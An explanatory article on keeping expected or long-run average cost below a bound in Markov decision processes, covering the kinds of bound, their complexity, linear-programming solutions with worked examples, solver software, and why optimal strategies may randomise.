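# Keeping expected or average cost below a bound in Markov decision processes, and what the theory guarantees for AI agents

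## What does it mean to keep expected cost below a bound?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, incurs a cost, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. MDPs date back to operations research in the 1950s and are now used in inventory control, telecommunications, software verification, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The cost can be money, time, or energy. For an AI agent built on a language model, it can be the number of tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads and writes and that its provider bills for.

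People who use Markov decision processes often want a strategy whose expected cost stays below a given bound. When the agent can see which state it is in, and the model lists every state and every probability, a computer can find such a strategy efficiently. Similar-sounding problems are much harder, such as keeping cost within a budget with 95% probability or acting on partial information about the state. The hardness results for those problems do not apply to the plain expected-cost problem, though it is easy to assume they do.

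### The model, its strategies and its costs

An MDP consists of a finite set $S$ of states, a starting state $s_0$, a finite set $A(s)$ of actions available in each state $s$, a probability $\delta(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a cost $c(a)$ for each action. A run is the whole sequence of states and actions that one execution produces. A history is the part of a run up to the present moment.

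*Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) uses the example of a commuter whose costs are minutes. Cycling to the office always takes 45 minutes. Driving takes 33 minutes on average, but one time in ten the traffic is heavy and the drive takes 71. Going by train takes 37 minutes if the train is on time, which has probability 9/10. If it is late, the commuter can wait three more minutes, again with a 9/10 chance that it comes, or go home and take the car or the bicycle.

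A strategy, or policy in reinforcement learning, is a rule that takes the history so far and returns a probability for each available action. A pure strategy always gives one action probability 1, while a randomised strategy may split the probability among several. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state. "Always drive" is pure and memoryless. "Wait for the train, but after three delays in a row go home and cycle" is also pure, but it needs memory because the commuter has to count the delays. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-Run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) formalises memory by giving a strategy a set of memory elements, a rule that updates the memory after each step, and a rule that picks the next action from the state and the memory. A memoryless strategy is then one with a single memory element. Fixing a strategy turns the MDP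 into a Markov chain, a random process without choices, in which every event has a definite probability and every cost an expected value.

What counts as the cost of a run depends on whether the task ends. For a task with an end, such as a journey, one marks a set $T$ of target states and adds up the costs until the run $\rho$ first enters it, at its $n$-th state:

$$\mathrm{TC}(\rho)=c(a_1)+c(a_2)+\dots+c(a_{n-1}).$$

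The total cost of a run that never reaches the target is infinite by convention, so a strategy with even a one-in-a-million chance of never finishing has infinite expected total cost. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, rule out such strategies by assuming that every strategy reaches the target with probability one.

An agent that works on indefinitely has no total worth computing, and there the natural quantity is the average cost per step in the long run, which the verification literature calls the mean payoff:

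$$\mathrm{AC}(\rho)=\limsup_{N\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}c(a_t).$$

The definition uses the limsup because the average cost may not have a limit. If an agent alternates between ever longer stretches of low-cost and high-cost actions, its average cost can oscillate forever. The limsup takes the upper end of that oscillation, which is the cautious choice for a cost. For strategies with finite memory, this choice makes no practical difference because, as Brázdil and colleagues note, the limit exists in almost every run.

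The threshold problem asks a yes-or-no question about these quantities. Given an MDP and a number $\ell$, is there a strategy $\sigma$ with

$$\mathbb{E}^{\sigma}[\mathrm{TC}]\le \ell\,?$$

The average-cost version replaces TC with AC. In both versions, $\sigma$ can be any strategy, using any amount of memory and randomness. The commuter's lowest expected time is 33 minutes, by car, so the answer is yes if $\ell$ is at least 33 and no otherwise.

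### Why a bound needs a second goal

The commuter's case also shows that a bound on a single cost adds little to ordinary minimisation when that cost is the only objective. One finds the strategy with the lowest cost and checks whether it meets the bound. If it doesn't, no strategy does. A bound becomes interesting when the low-cost actions do worse on something else that matters.

Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is a book-length treatment of problems in which a single controller has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and minimises one cost while keeping the others within set limits. Reinforcement learning usually optimises a reward instead. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes a constrained MDP as an MDP with several reward functions, one of which sets the objective while the others restrict what the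 strategy may do. It gives a practical reason for using several, which is that the problems people want to solve are often easiest to specify with more than one objective. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the average-cost version with cost functions $C_1,\dots,C_m$ and limits $l_1,\dots,l_m$. A strategy is admissible if its average cost under each $C_i$ stays within $l_i$.

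The smallest example worth having has one state and two actions. An agent receives an endless stream of tasks and answers each one in a deep mode, which costs 10 and earns a reward of 1.0, or in a light mode, which costs 2 and earns 0.6. Its average cost must be at most 4. If the agent uses deep mode for a fraction $p$ of the tasks, then

$$\text{average cost}=10p+2(1-p)=2+8p,\qquad \text{average reward}=0.6+0.4p.$$

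The bound requires $2+8p\le 4$, so $p$ can be at most one quarter. At $p=1/4$ the average cost per task is exactly 4 and the average reward is 0.7. Without the bound, the agent would always choose deep mode, at a cost of 10. If it only minimized cost, it would always choose light mode, for a reward of 0.6, and the bound of 4 would have no effect. Between those extremes, each extra unit of average cost adds 0.05 to the average reward. A bound of 10 or more changes nothing, and no strategy can satisfy a bound below 2.

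With a second goal, the threshold problem is to decide whether a single strategy can meet two bounds. For example, there is a strategy with average reward at least 0.7 and average cost at most 4. No strategy can reach an average reward of 0.71 within the same cost bound, because that would require deep mode for 27.5% of the tasks and an average cost of 4.2.

### Four readings of "below the bound"

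An agent can use "deep mode a quarter of the time" in more than one way. For example, it could choose a mode at random before the first task and keep it forever, picking deep mode with probability 1/4 and light mode otherwise. Its expected average cost is $\tfrac14\cdot 10+\tfrac34\cdot 2=4$, as required, and its expected reward is 0.7. But no single run costs 4 per task, because each run costs either 10 per task, with probability 1/4, or 2.

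*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) optimises over such mixtures, in which the agent draws one pure memoryless strategy at the start and follows it for ever. A mixture of at most two strategies is enough for the optimum. Whether such a mixture is acceptable depends on whether average performance matters or the result of each run. Brázdil and colleagues explain the difference with a file server that gives a user a 20% chance of a connection at 2000 kB/s and an 80% chance of one at 20 kB/s. The mean is $0.2\cdot 2000+0.8\cdot 20=416$ kB/s, although no user ever gets that speed. An administrator who cares about the total amount of data the server moves can reasonably use this mean. A single user cares about the chance of getting and keeping a fast connection, say 1500 kB/s or more, which is only 20%. Because speed is a benefit rather than a cost,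 the bound here is a minimum. A requirement of at least 400 kB/s is met in expectation, but each user has an 80% chance of a connection that falls short of it.

A bound in expectation, $\mathbb{E}^\sigma[\mathrm{AC}]\le b$, suits someone who runs the agent many times independently and cares about the total cost, but someone who runs it only once will want the average cost of that run to stay within the bound with probability 1, $\mathbb{P}^\sigma[\mathrm{AC}\le b]=1$. The agent can achieve this without losing reward by choosing deep mode independently for each task with probability 1/4. By the law of large numbers, its average cost then converges to 4 with probability 1.

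Even this guarantee does not limit the bill for any given month, because overspending for a finite time does not change the long-run average. Suppose the agent answers the first million tasks in deep mode, overspending by six million units, and then uses deep mode for one task in four. After $N$ tasks the average excess per task is $6{,}000{,}000/N$, which shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, so the long-run average is still 4, exactly on the bound.

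To limit the actual bill, one can require the total cost to stay within a budget $\ell$ with probability at least $\alpha$: $\mathbb{P}^\sigma[\mathrm{TC}\le \ell]\ge\alpha$. For 100 tasks, a budget of 400 covers at most 25 answers in deep mode. The coin-tossing agent uses deep mode 25 times on average, but has about a 45% chance of using it more often and exceeding the budget. The commuter's choice also changes if the requirement is to arrive within 40 minutes with probability at least 0.95. Driving fails because heavy traffic comes one day in ten, and cycling fails because it always takes 45 minutes. Waiting for the train succeeds 99% of the time, although it takes longer on average than driving. Haase and Kiefer similarly note that someone who does not want to be late may do better to walk than to wait for a bus that saves time on average.

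Bounds of this type limit how often the agent overspends, but not by how much. Suppose deep mode costs 5 or 15 with equal chance, so that its mean is still 10, and the agent has four tasks and a budget of 16. One deep answer and three light ones cost 11 or 21, so a requirement to stay within budget with probability one half allows the agent one deep answer. If that answer comes first and costs 15, the agent can no longer stay within budget. To maximise reward, it should then answer the other three tasks in deep mode too, since the extra spending doesn't make the probability any worse.

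The strictest requirement is that the bound hold in every run the strategy can produce, however improbable. The probabilities of outcomes then don't matter, only which outcomes are possible. In the four-task example, the agent can never risk deep mode, since 21 exceeds 16, and its reward falls to 0.6 per task, whereas a bound on expected cost would still allow 0.7. A commuter who must always reach work within 60 minutes cannot drive or wait indefinitely for a train, but can cycle. Randour and colleagues meet the same guarantee with a lower average time by having the commuter try the train, then go home and cycle after three consecutive delays. This strategy never takes more than 58 minutes and takes about 37.3 on average, compared with 45 for cycling straight away and 33 for driving.

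"Always" can refer to the end of the task or to every moment on the way. With the original fixed costs of 10 and 2, an agent that repeats the pattern light, light, light, deep never exceeds its allowance. After each of the first four tasks it has spent 2, 4, 6 and 16, against an allowance of 4, 8, 12 and 16. The pattern deep, light, light, light also costs 16 per block, but it exceeds the allowance on the first task by spending 10 against 4. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treats these versions as separate kinds of constraint, listing expectation, chance and almost-sure constraints and their "anytime" variants. Its conference abstract gives the example of a vehicle with an anytime limit on fuel so that it reaches its destination, a limit in expectation on CO2, and a limit on wear and tear that holds with a given probability.

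*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses an intermediate form. It bounds expected cost, with later costs counting for less, but requires the bound to hold from each point onward, after every history that can occur. The agent that draws lots once would fail this type of bound, because once it has answered its first task in deep mode, its expected cost from then on is 10 per task.

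### P, NP, PSPACE and EXP

The difficulty of a threshold problem depends heavily on which of these bounds it contains. Complexity theory measures difficulty by the time or memory an algorithm needs as the input grows, and sorts problems into classes by the worst case. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. As a rule of thumb, these are the problems computers can handle at scale.

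NP contains the problems for which a yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which is nothing for a computer, but nobody knows a way of finding such a group that is significantly faster than trying them all. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXP allows exponential time. Each class contains the one before it:

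$$\mathrm{P}\subseteq\mathrm{NP}\subseteq\mathrm{PSPACE}\subseteq\mathrm{EXP}.$$

*For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) explains that P lies inside PSPACE because a fast algorithm does not have time to fill much memory. The reverse seems unlikely, since an algorithm can reuse memory but not time.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. A problem can be in PSPACE without being PSPACE-hard. The expected-cost problem is in PSPACE because it is in P, and everything in P is also in PSPACE. A polynomial-time algorithm for a PSPACE-hard problem would be a major breakthrough, because it would make every problem in PSPACE, including every problem in NP, solvable in polynomial time.

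No one has proved that P and PSPACE differ, though hardly anyone believes they are equal. "PSPACE-hard" therefore means "not solvable in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE". An EXP-hard problem certainly has no polynomial-time algorithm, because theorists have proved that P and EXP differ. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time with Square-Root Space*, showed that any computation can run in memory roughly equal to the square root of its running time, and described this as "a little progress" on whether P equals PSPACE. The AI results of autumn 2026 have not settled the question either. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a tighter simulation of the same general kind for single-tape machines, but does not separate P from PSPACE. In November, Anthropic released a machine-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP*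 (2026), judged that it offers no technique for separating the traditional classes.

All this depends on how we measure the length of the input, and the choice matters a great deal for budgets. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, follow the usual convention that a model's size grows with the number of states and the number of binary digits in its costs and probabilities. A budget of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write down, but an algorithm that keeps a separate record for every amount the agent might have spent so far needs a million records per state. Ten more digits in the budget multiply that by about a thousand. Such an algorithm is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that its running time is polynomial in the budget itself but exponential in the number of digits. It may run quickly with a budget of 400 units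 and a modest number of states, yet be useless with a budget in the billions, counted one unit at a time.

If a bound has to hold with a given probability, the agent needs to track what it has spent, because the best action can depend on how much of the budget is left. An agent that minimises expected total cost can choose its actions from the current state alone, because nothing it does next changes what it has already spent. Haase and Kiefer describe minimising expected total cost as a classical problem that linear programming solves in polynomial time, with the costs written in binary.

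## How is a strategy found when the model is known?

The standard method turns the search for a strategy into a linear program, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. The probabilities with which the strategy picks each action do not work directly as the unknowns, because expected cost is not linear in them. It depends on the chance of being in each state, and after five steps that chance involves products of up to five of these probabilities.

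To avoid this difficulty, the program's unknowns are the expected number of times the agent picks each action in each state, rather than the probability of picking that action when in that state. These numbers make up the strategy's occupation measure, and every expected cost is a weighted sum of them. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the classic account of this approach.

### Total cost until a goal is reached

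Take a task that ends when the agent reaches a target set $T$. For each state $s$ outside $T$ and each action $a$, let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the agent takes $a$ in $s$ before the task ends. This is a count, so it can exceed one. The expected total cost is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{TC}]=\sum_{s,a}c(a)\,x(s,a).$$

Not every table of non-negative numbers can be an occupation measure. An agent leaves each state as often as it enters it, if the start of the task counts as an entry, so the numbers must satisfy an equation for every state outside the target:

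$$\sum_{a}x(s,a)=\mathbf{1}[s=s_0]+\sum_{s',a'}x(s',a')\,\delta(s',a',s).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[s=s_0]$ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others. This condition is called flow conservation, by analogy with water in pipes. For the commuter who takes the train and always waits when it is late, let $w$ be the expected number of three-minute waits. The train is late one morning in ten, and one wait in ten leads to another, so $w=\tfrac1{10}+\tfrac1{10}w$ and $w=\tfrac19$. The journey takes $37+3\cdot\tfrac19$ minutes on average, or 37 minutes and 20 seconds.

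The cost bound adds one inequality, $\sum c(a)\,x(s,a)\le\ell$. A second bound, for example on money or fuel, would add another. The quantity the agent should maximise or minimise is also a weighted sum of the unknowns $x(s,a)$.

Once a solver has found the best $x$, the strategy follows by division:

$$\sigma(a\mid s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{b}x(s,b)}.$$

If the denominator is zero, the agent never visits that state and any action will do. With these probabilities fixed, the flow equations have only one solution, so the expected counts under $\sigma$ are the ones the solver returned. The expected counts of any strategy, however much memory it uses, also satisfy the equations. The program therefore covers every strategy, and an agent that ignores its history can do as well as one that uses it.

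An agent that retries a task until it succeeds makes a good small example. A light attempt costs 2 and succeeds with probability 1/4, and a deep attempt costs 10 and succeeds with probability 4/5. Light attempts alone cost 8 on average but take four tries. Deep attempts alone take 1.25 tries but cost 12.5. Suppose the agent should finish in as few tries as possible with an expected cost of at most 10. Writing $x_L$ and $x_D$ for the expected numbers of light and deep attempts, the program is

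$$\text{minimise } x_L+x_D\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_L+x_D=1+\tfrac34x_L+\tfrac15x_D,\qquad 2x_L+10x_D\le 10,$$

with both unknowns non-negative. The solution is $x_L=20/9$ and $x_D=5/9$, about 2.8 tries in all. Deep attempts make up one fifth of the total, so the agent should choose deep mode with probability 1/5 at each try. To check this, note that a try then costs 3.6 on average and succeeds with probability 0.36, which gives an expected total of exactly 10.

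All this assumes that the agent reaches the target with probability one, whatever strategy it follows and whatever state it is in. Otherwise, the program can give a wrong answer. For example, a model might contain a room that the agent can't reach from the start, but where it could stay for ever and earn a reward of 1 per step. In the room's flow equation, the count for "stay" appears on both sides and cancels. A solver that maximises reward can then increase the count without limit, and it will report an unlimited reward that no strategy can earn. When the program only minimises costs that are all positive, such loops do no harm, because they would add to the cost and the solver sets their counts to zero.

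The same program covers problems in which later costs count for less. Discounting each step by a factor $\gamma$ is equivalent to ending the task with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, which is enough to guarantee that the task eventually ends.

### Long-run average cost

If the task never ends, the expected counts are infinite, and the unknown $x(s,a)$ becomes the long-run fraction of steps in which the agent is in $s$ and takes $a$. The simplest case is a unichain model. In such a model, every memoryless strategy eventually confines the agent to a single recurrent class, a set of states that it keeps revisiting for ever. The program for maximising average reward $r$ under a bound $b$ on average cost is then

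$$\text{maximise }\sum_{s,a}r(a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a x(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}x(s',a')\,\delta(s',a',s)\ \text{ for all }s,$$

$$\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)=1,\qquad\sum_{s,a}c(a)\,x(s,a)\le b,\qquad x\ge0.$$

The starting state no longer appears because it doesn't affect the agent's long-run average here. The same division as before gives the strategy.

The deep/light agent from the previous section has one state, which every action leads back to, so flow conservation is automatic. With $d$ and $l$ for the fractions of tasks it answers in deep and light mode, the program is

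$$\text{maximise } 1.0\,d+0.6\,l\quad\text{subject to}\quad d+l=1,\qquad 10d+2l\le4,\qquad d,l\ge0.$$

The solution is the mixture already found by hand, $d=1/4$ and $l=3/4$, with an average reward of 0.7.

A linear program also has a dual, a second program whose solution assigns a multiplier to each constraint. Here the multiplier on the cost constraint is 0.05 units of reward per unit of cost, the rate at which the best average reward rises with the allowed average cost. Subtracting 0.05 times the cost from the reward gives $1.0-0.05\cdot10=0.5$ for a deep answer and $0.6-0.05\cdot2=0.5$ for a light one. Every mixture of the two also gives 0.5, so the average reward is always 0.5 plus 0.05 times the average cost. With an average cost of at most 4, the average reward cannot exceed 0.7. Anyone can check this argument without knowing how the solver reached its answer, and the dual provides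 a similar one for every linear program that has an optimum.

Flow conservation starts to matter as soon as an action has consequences. Suppose one light answer in four brings the customer back with a complaint, and that the complaint takes up the agent's next step, costs 6 and earns nothing. There are now two states, "new task" and "complaint". Let $f$ be the fraction of steps the agent spends on complaints. Then

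$$f=\tfrac14l,\qquad d+l+f=1,\qquad 10d+2l+6f\le4.$$

The optimum is $l=2/3$ and $d=f=1/6$, and the average reward falls to about 0.57. Complaints take up one step in six, and the agent has no choice to make in those steps. New tasks take up the other five sixths of the steps, and deep answers take up one sixth, so the strategy gives a new task a deep answer with probability $\tfrac16\big/\tfrac56=\tfrac15$.

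### What an average promises over a finite run

No agent runs for ever, so it matters how far the expected bill after $T$ steps can stray from $T$ times the average. For a memoryless strategy with average cost $g$, the answer lies in a number $h(s)$ for each state, the bias, which measures the lasting difference in total cost between starting in one state and starting in another. The biases satisfy

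$$h(s)+g=\bar c(s)+\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,h(s'),$$

where $\bar c(s)$ is the expected cost of the next step and $P(s,s')$ the probability that it leads to $s'$. Rearranged, the equation gives the expected cost of one step as $g$, plus the bias of the current state, minus the expected bias of the next. Over a run, each bias that enters with a minus sign at one step returns with a plus sign at the next, and only the first and last survive:

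$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost of }T\text{ steps}\big]=gT+h(\text{start})-\mathbb{E}[h(\text{end})].$$

For the agent that handles complaints, $g=4$. Only differences in bias matter, so we can set $h(\text{new task})=0$. A complaint costs 6, which is 2 more than the average, and leads back to a new task, so $h(\text{complaint})=2$. After many steps the agent is at a complaint with probability 1/6. Its expected cost over 100 steps is therefore about 399.7 if it begins with a new task and about 401.7 if it begins with a complaint, and the gap would still be 2 over a million steps.

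In general, the expected cost can exceed $gT$ by at most the difference between the largest and smallest bias, which can be very large. Suppose a state costs 10 per step, the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving it at each step, and every step after that costs 4. The long-run average is exactly 4 per step, but the expected total cost can be 60,000 higher than that average suggests. Anyone relying on an average-cost bound for a month's work should compute the biases as well as the average.

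The formula applies only to expectations. The original deep/light agent has a single state and therefore no bias, but its actual cost over 100 tasks still has a standard deviation of about 35.

When the bound applies to the expected cost over a fixed number of steps, a linear program can impose it directly. The program needs a separate copy of every state for each step, with its own unknowns $x_t(s,a)$, so its size grows in proportion to the number of steps. It is usually practical to solve for 100 steps but not for a billion, and the method is pseudo-polynomial in the number of steps.

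### When the agent can settle in different places

Many models are not unichain, so the agent's early choices or luck may determine where it spends the rest of its time. Brázdil and colleagues solve this general case using end components. An end component is a set of states, together with a set of actions available in them, that the agent cannot leave by using those actions and within which it can use them to get from any state to any other. The agent can therefore stay in an end component forever and keep visiting all of its states.

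Under any strategy, the states and actions that the agent uses infinitely often form an end component with probability one. Costs incurred before the agent settles there do not affect the long-run average. There can be exponentially many end components, but it is enough to consider the maximal ones, which are not contained in any larger end component. Maximal end components do not overlap, so there are at most as many as there are states, and a graph algorithm finds them all in polynomial time. The phantom loops that spoil the total-cost program are also end components outside the target.

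Suppose a buyer must choose once between an auction and a direct purchase to get a supply contract, which then lasts forever. The auction leads with probability 0.3 to a contract that costs 1 per step, and with probability 0.7 to one that costs 5 per step. The direct purchase leads to a contract that costs 4 per step. Each of the three contracts is an end component. The average-cost program for the unichain case would put all its weight on the contract that costs 1, since a state that leads only to itself always satisfies flow conservation. Its optimal value would be 1. But the buyer cannot choose the outcome of the auction, so no strategy can bring the expected average cost below $0.3\cdot1+0.7\cdot5=3.8$.

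Long-run frequencies describe what the agent does after it has settled, but contain nothing about the odds of settling there. Brázdil and colleagues therefore use two sets of unknowns. The transient flow $y(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the agent takes $a$ in $s$ before it settles, and $z(s)$ is the probability that it settles on reaching $s$. The long-run frequencies are $x(s,a)$, as before. In the notation used here, with all unknowns non-negative, their program for a cost bound $b$ is

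$$\mathbf{1}[s=s_0]+\sum_{s',a'}y(s',a')\,\delta(s',a',s)=\sum_a y(s,a)+z(s)\quad\text{for every state }s,$$

$$\sum_{s\ \text{in some}\ C}z(s)=1,\qquad\sum_{s\in C}z(s)=\sum_{(s,a)\in C}x(s,a)\quad\text{for every maximal end component }C,$$

$$\sum_{s',a'}x(s',a')\,\delta(s',a',s)=\sum_a x(s,a)\quad\text{for every state }s,\qquad\sum_{s,a}c(a)\,x(s,a)\le b.$$

The equation for $y$ is the flow conservation of the total-cost program, except that settling in a component replaces reaching the target. The equation for $x$ comes from the unichain program. The condition on each $C$ links the two by making the share of long-run activity in a component equal to the probability of settling there. A requirement on average reward would add one more inequality in $x$. For the buyer who holds an auction, the condition on each $C$ forces the frequencies of the first two contracts to be 0.3 and 0.7, and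 the program returns the correct value of 3.8. With a bound of 3.9, the buyer could also toss a coin to choose between the auction and the direct purchase.

The strategy has two phases. In the first, the agent follows the flow $y$ until it reaches a maximal end component, and it reaches each one with the probability that the solution prescribes. It can get from any state of the component to any other, so it can then move to the part where its long-run behaviour should begin. There it switches to the second phase and picks actions in proportion to $x(s,a)$ from then on. The switch may be random, but the agent only has to remember which phase it is in.

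Brázdil and colleagues prove that every solution of this program yields a two-phase strategy that meets the bounds, and that the program has a solution whenever any strategy can meet them. The second claim is harder to prove because it covers strategies with unlimited memory whose long-run frequencies may never converge. Earlier work gave only an NP procedure for several average-cost objectives, and Brázdil and colleagues found an error in it.

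A related program can handle some bounds that must hold with a given probability. In *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015) maximise an expected average while requiring the average of a run to pass a threshold with a set probability. One of their examples is an investor who wants the highest expected return, subject to a 95% chance that the long-run average is not a loss. They split each frequency into parts according to which requirements the contributing runs help to meet.

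Applied to the deep/light agent, the technique might use $d_1$ and $l_1$ for the runs that keep average cost within 4, and $d_2$ and $l_2$ for the rest. If 95% of runs must keep the bound, the program requires

$$d_1+l_1\ge0.95,\qquad d_1+l_1+d_2+l_2=1,\qquad 10d_1+2l_1\le4(d_1+l_1).$$

The best expected reward is $0.95\cdot0.7+0.05\cdot1.0=0.715$, with the other 5% of runs in deep mode throughout. For a single reward function, the method takes polynomial time. With many reward functions and a separate probability for each, the time grows exponentially in the number of rewards but remains polynomial in the size of the model. So a probability in the requirement does not by itself make a problem hard. In these problems the probability applies to a long-run average, so the agent does not need to track how much of a budget is left.

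### How much computation this takes

The programs are small compared with the models they come from. For a model with 1,000 states and five actions in each, Brázdil and colleagues' program has 11,000 unknowns and between 2,000 and 3,000 constraints. Linear programming is in P, so the threshold problem for expected average cost is too, even with several bounds at once. The same holds for expected total cost if the task is assumed to end.

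Constructing a strategy is no harder than deciding whether one exists, because the solution that proves one exists already contains the strategy's probabilities. To find the lowest achievable cost, the solver makes cost the objective instead of a constraint. Only a complete description of the possible trade-offs between objectives is hard to compute. Brázdil and colleagues' algorithm for it takes exponential time, but they can approximate the trade-off curve in time polynomial in the size of the model, the largest reward and the inverse of the permitted error. This time is still exponential in the number of objectives, which matters little when there are only a cost and a reward.

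Until November 2026, linear programming was known to take polynomial time only in a qualified sense. Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method showed in 1979 that linear programming is in P, but Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic operations the method needs grows with the number of digits in the data. A model with probabilities given to fifty decimal places could take more operations than the same model with probabilities given to five. Researchers wanted a strongly polynomial algorithm, for which the number of operations depends only on the number of unknowns and constraints. The mathematician Stephen Smale listed whether such an algorithm exists as the ninth of his problems for the twenty-first century.

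Whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm was still an open question in February 2026, when Natura (2026), in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial*, proved that short routes to a solution exist if an algorithm may move in certain directions through the set of solutions instead of only along its edges. There was still no efficient way to find such a route. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on 24 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, the algorithm is deterministic, the paper is 58 pages long, and OpenAI has formalised its key claims in the proof-checking language Lean.

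For a model written out state by state, the number of arithmetic operations needed to find a strategy within a cost bound therefore depends only on how many states, actions and bounds there are. If the numbers in the model have more digits, each operation takes longer, but no more operations are needed. This strengthens the earlier result but doesn't change the problem's complexity class, since it was already in P.

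The simplex method, which many solvers use, moves from corner to corner along the edges of the set of solutions. In the same release, OpenAI proved that for some linear programs the shortest such path is longer than any polynomial in the size of the program, so a simplex method of this traditional kind cannot be polynomial in every case. Huiberts considers the practical relevance limited. The smallest example has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, and real solvers slightly alter the data as they go, which in theory also makes the simplex method polynomial. The result doesn't affect the complexity of keeping expected cost below a bound, because other algorithms solve every linear program in polynomial time.

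A third result in the release concerns the strictest reading of a bound, in which the average must stay within it in every possible run. Chance can then be treated as an opponent, which makes the problem a two-player game about an average. In 2015, Chatterjee and colleagues wrote that no polynomial-time algorithm was known for such games. Kalai lists one for zero-sum stochastic games in which both players see everything, a class that includes these games.

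### Software

Three free tools implement these methods. PRISM and Storm are model checkers, which compute probabilities and expected costs from a description of a system. Both can find strategies that satisfy several bounds on expected total cost. MultiGain, an extension of PRISM, handles several long-run averages by building the linear program of Brázdil and colleagues and passing it to a general solver. Storm also supports several long-run averages, but doesn't use that linear program.

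On an ordinary workstation, PRISM and Storm can handle models with millions of states. A model with ten million states, three actions in each and two possible outcomes per action has 60 million transition probabilities, which fit into about a gigabyte of memory. The linear program for such a model would have at least 30 million unknowns, and a general solver usually becomes too slow well before that, so MultiGain is better suited to smaller models.

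For large models, the tools usually rely on value iteration, which starts with a rough estimate of the future cost from each state and repeatedly improves it using the estimates for the states that can come next. This solves problems with one objective. To handle a cost bound, the tools can subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, solve the resulting single-objective problem, and adjust the penalty. For the deep/light agent, a penalty of 0 gives deep mode, with cost 10 and reward 1.0, and a penalty of 0.2 gives light mode, with cost 2 and reward 0.6. On a plot of reward against cost, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.05. Solving again with a penalty of 0.05 shows that no strategy lies above the line. At a cost of 4, the line gives a reward of 0.7, which matches the linear program's result.

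Basic value iteration doesn't guarantee accurate values, because it stops once its estimates barely change from one round to the next. This can happen while they are still far from the true values, especially in models that the agent moves through slowly. PRISM and Storm both offer variants that compute an upper and a lower limit for each value and stop only when the two are close. These variants are better for checking that expected cost stays below a bound, since it does whenever the upper limit is below that bound.

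## Why may the strategy need randomness or memory?

An agent that only has to minimise its expected total or average cost never needs to randomise or remember anything, because some pure memoryless strategy is always optimal. It may need to do so when a second quantity is also bounded. For example, the deep/light agent has only two pure memoryless strategies. Always choosing deep costs 10 per task, which breaks the bound of 4, and always choosing light earns 0.6 when 0.7 is possible within the bound.

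The loss from ruling out randomness can be much larger. With a bound of 9.9, the agent could use deep mode for almost 99% of its tasks and earn 0.995, but always using light mode would still be the only pure memoryless strategy within the bound. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that the loss can be as large as the whole difference between the best strategy and the worst.

### One random choice per bound

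The solutions of a linear program form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. If the program has an optimum, it has one at a corner. In a unichain model with no cost bound, each corner corresponds to a pure memoryless strategy, and each edge joins two strategies that choose differently in one state. For the deep/light agent, the polytope is a line segment with "always deep" at one end and "always light" at the other.

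A cost bound cuts through this shape and creates new corners where the cut crosses an edge. At such a corner, the agent mixes two actions in one state and takes a fixed action in every other state. A second bound can create corners inside a two-dimensional face, where the agent mixes two actions in each of two states, or three actions in one state.

In general, the number of non-zero unknowns at a corner is at most the number of independent constraints. The average-cost program has $|S|$ flow equations, one of which follows from the others, and the condition that the frequencies add up to 1. That makes $|S|$ independent constraints, and $k$ cost bounds bring the total to $|S|+k$. If the agent keeps visiting every state, each state needs at least one action with a positive frequency, which leaves at most $k$ extra actions across all states. A state that the agent stops visiting drops out of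 the count together with its equation.

Suppose half of the agent's tasks are routine and half are tricky. A deep answer still costs 10 and earns 1.0, while a light one costs 2 and earns 0.8 on a routine task but only 0.4 on a tricky one. If the average cost can be at most 4, the agent should answer every routine task in light mode and toss a fair coin to choose the mode for each tricky one, which earns 0.75 on average. Now suppose there is a second bound: deep answers to tricky tasks use a search tool, and the agent may use the tool on at most 20% of all tasks. It should then use deep mode with probability 40% on each tricky task and, with the remaining budget, with probability 10% on each routine one. With two bounds, the agent randomizes on both types of task, and its average reward is 0.73.

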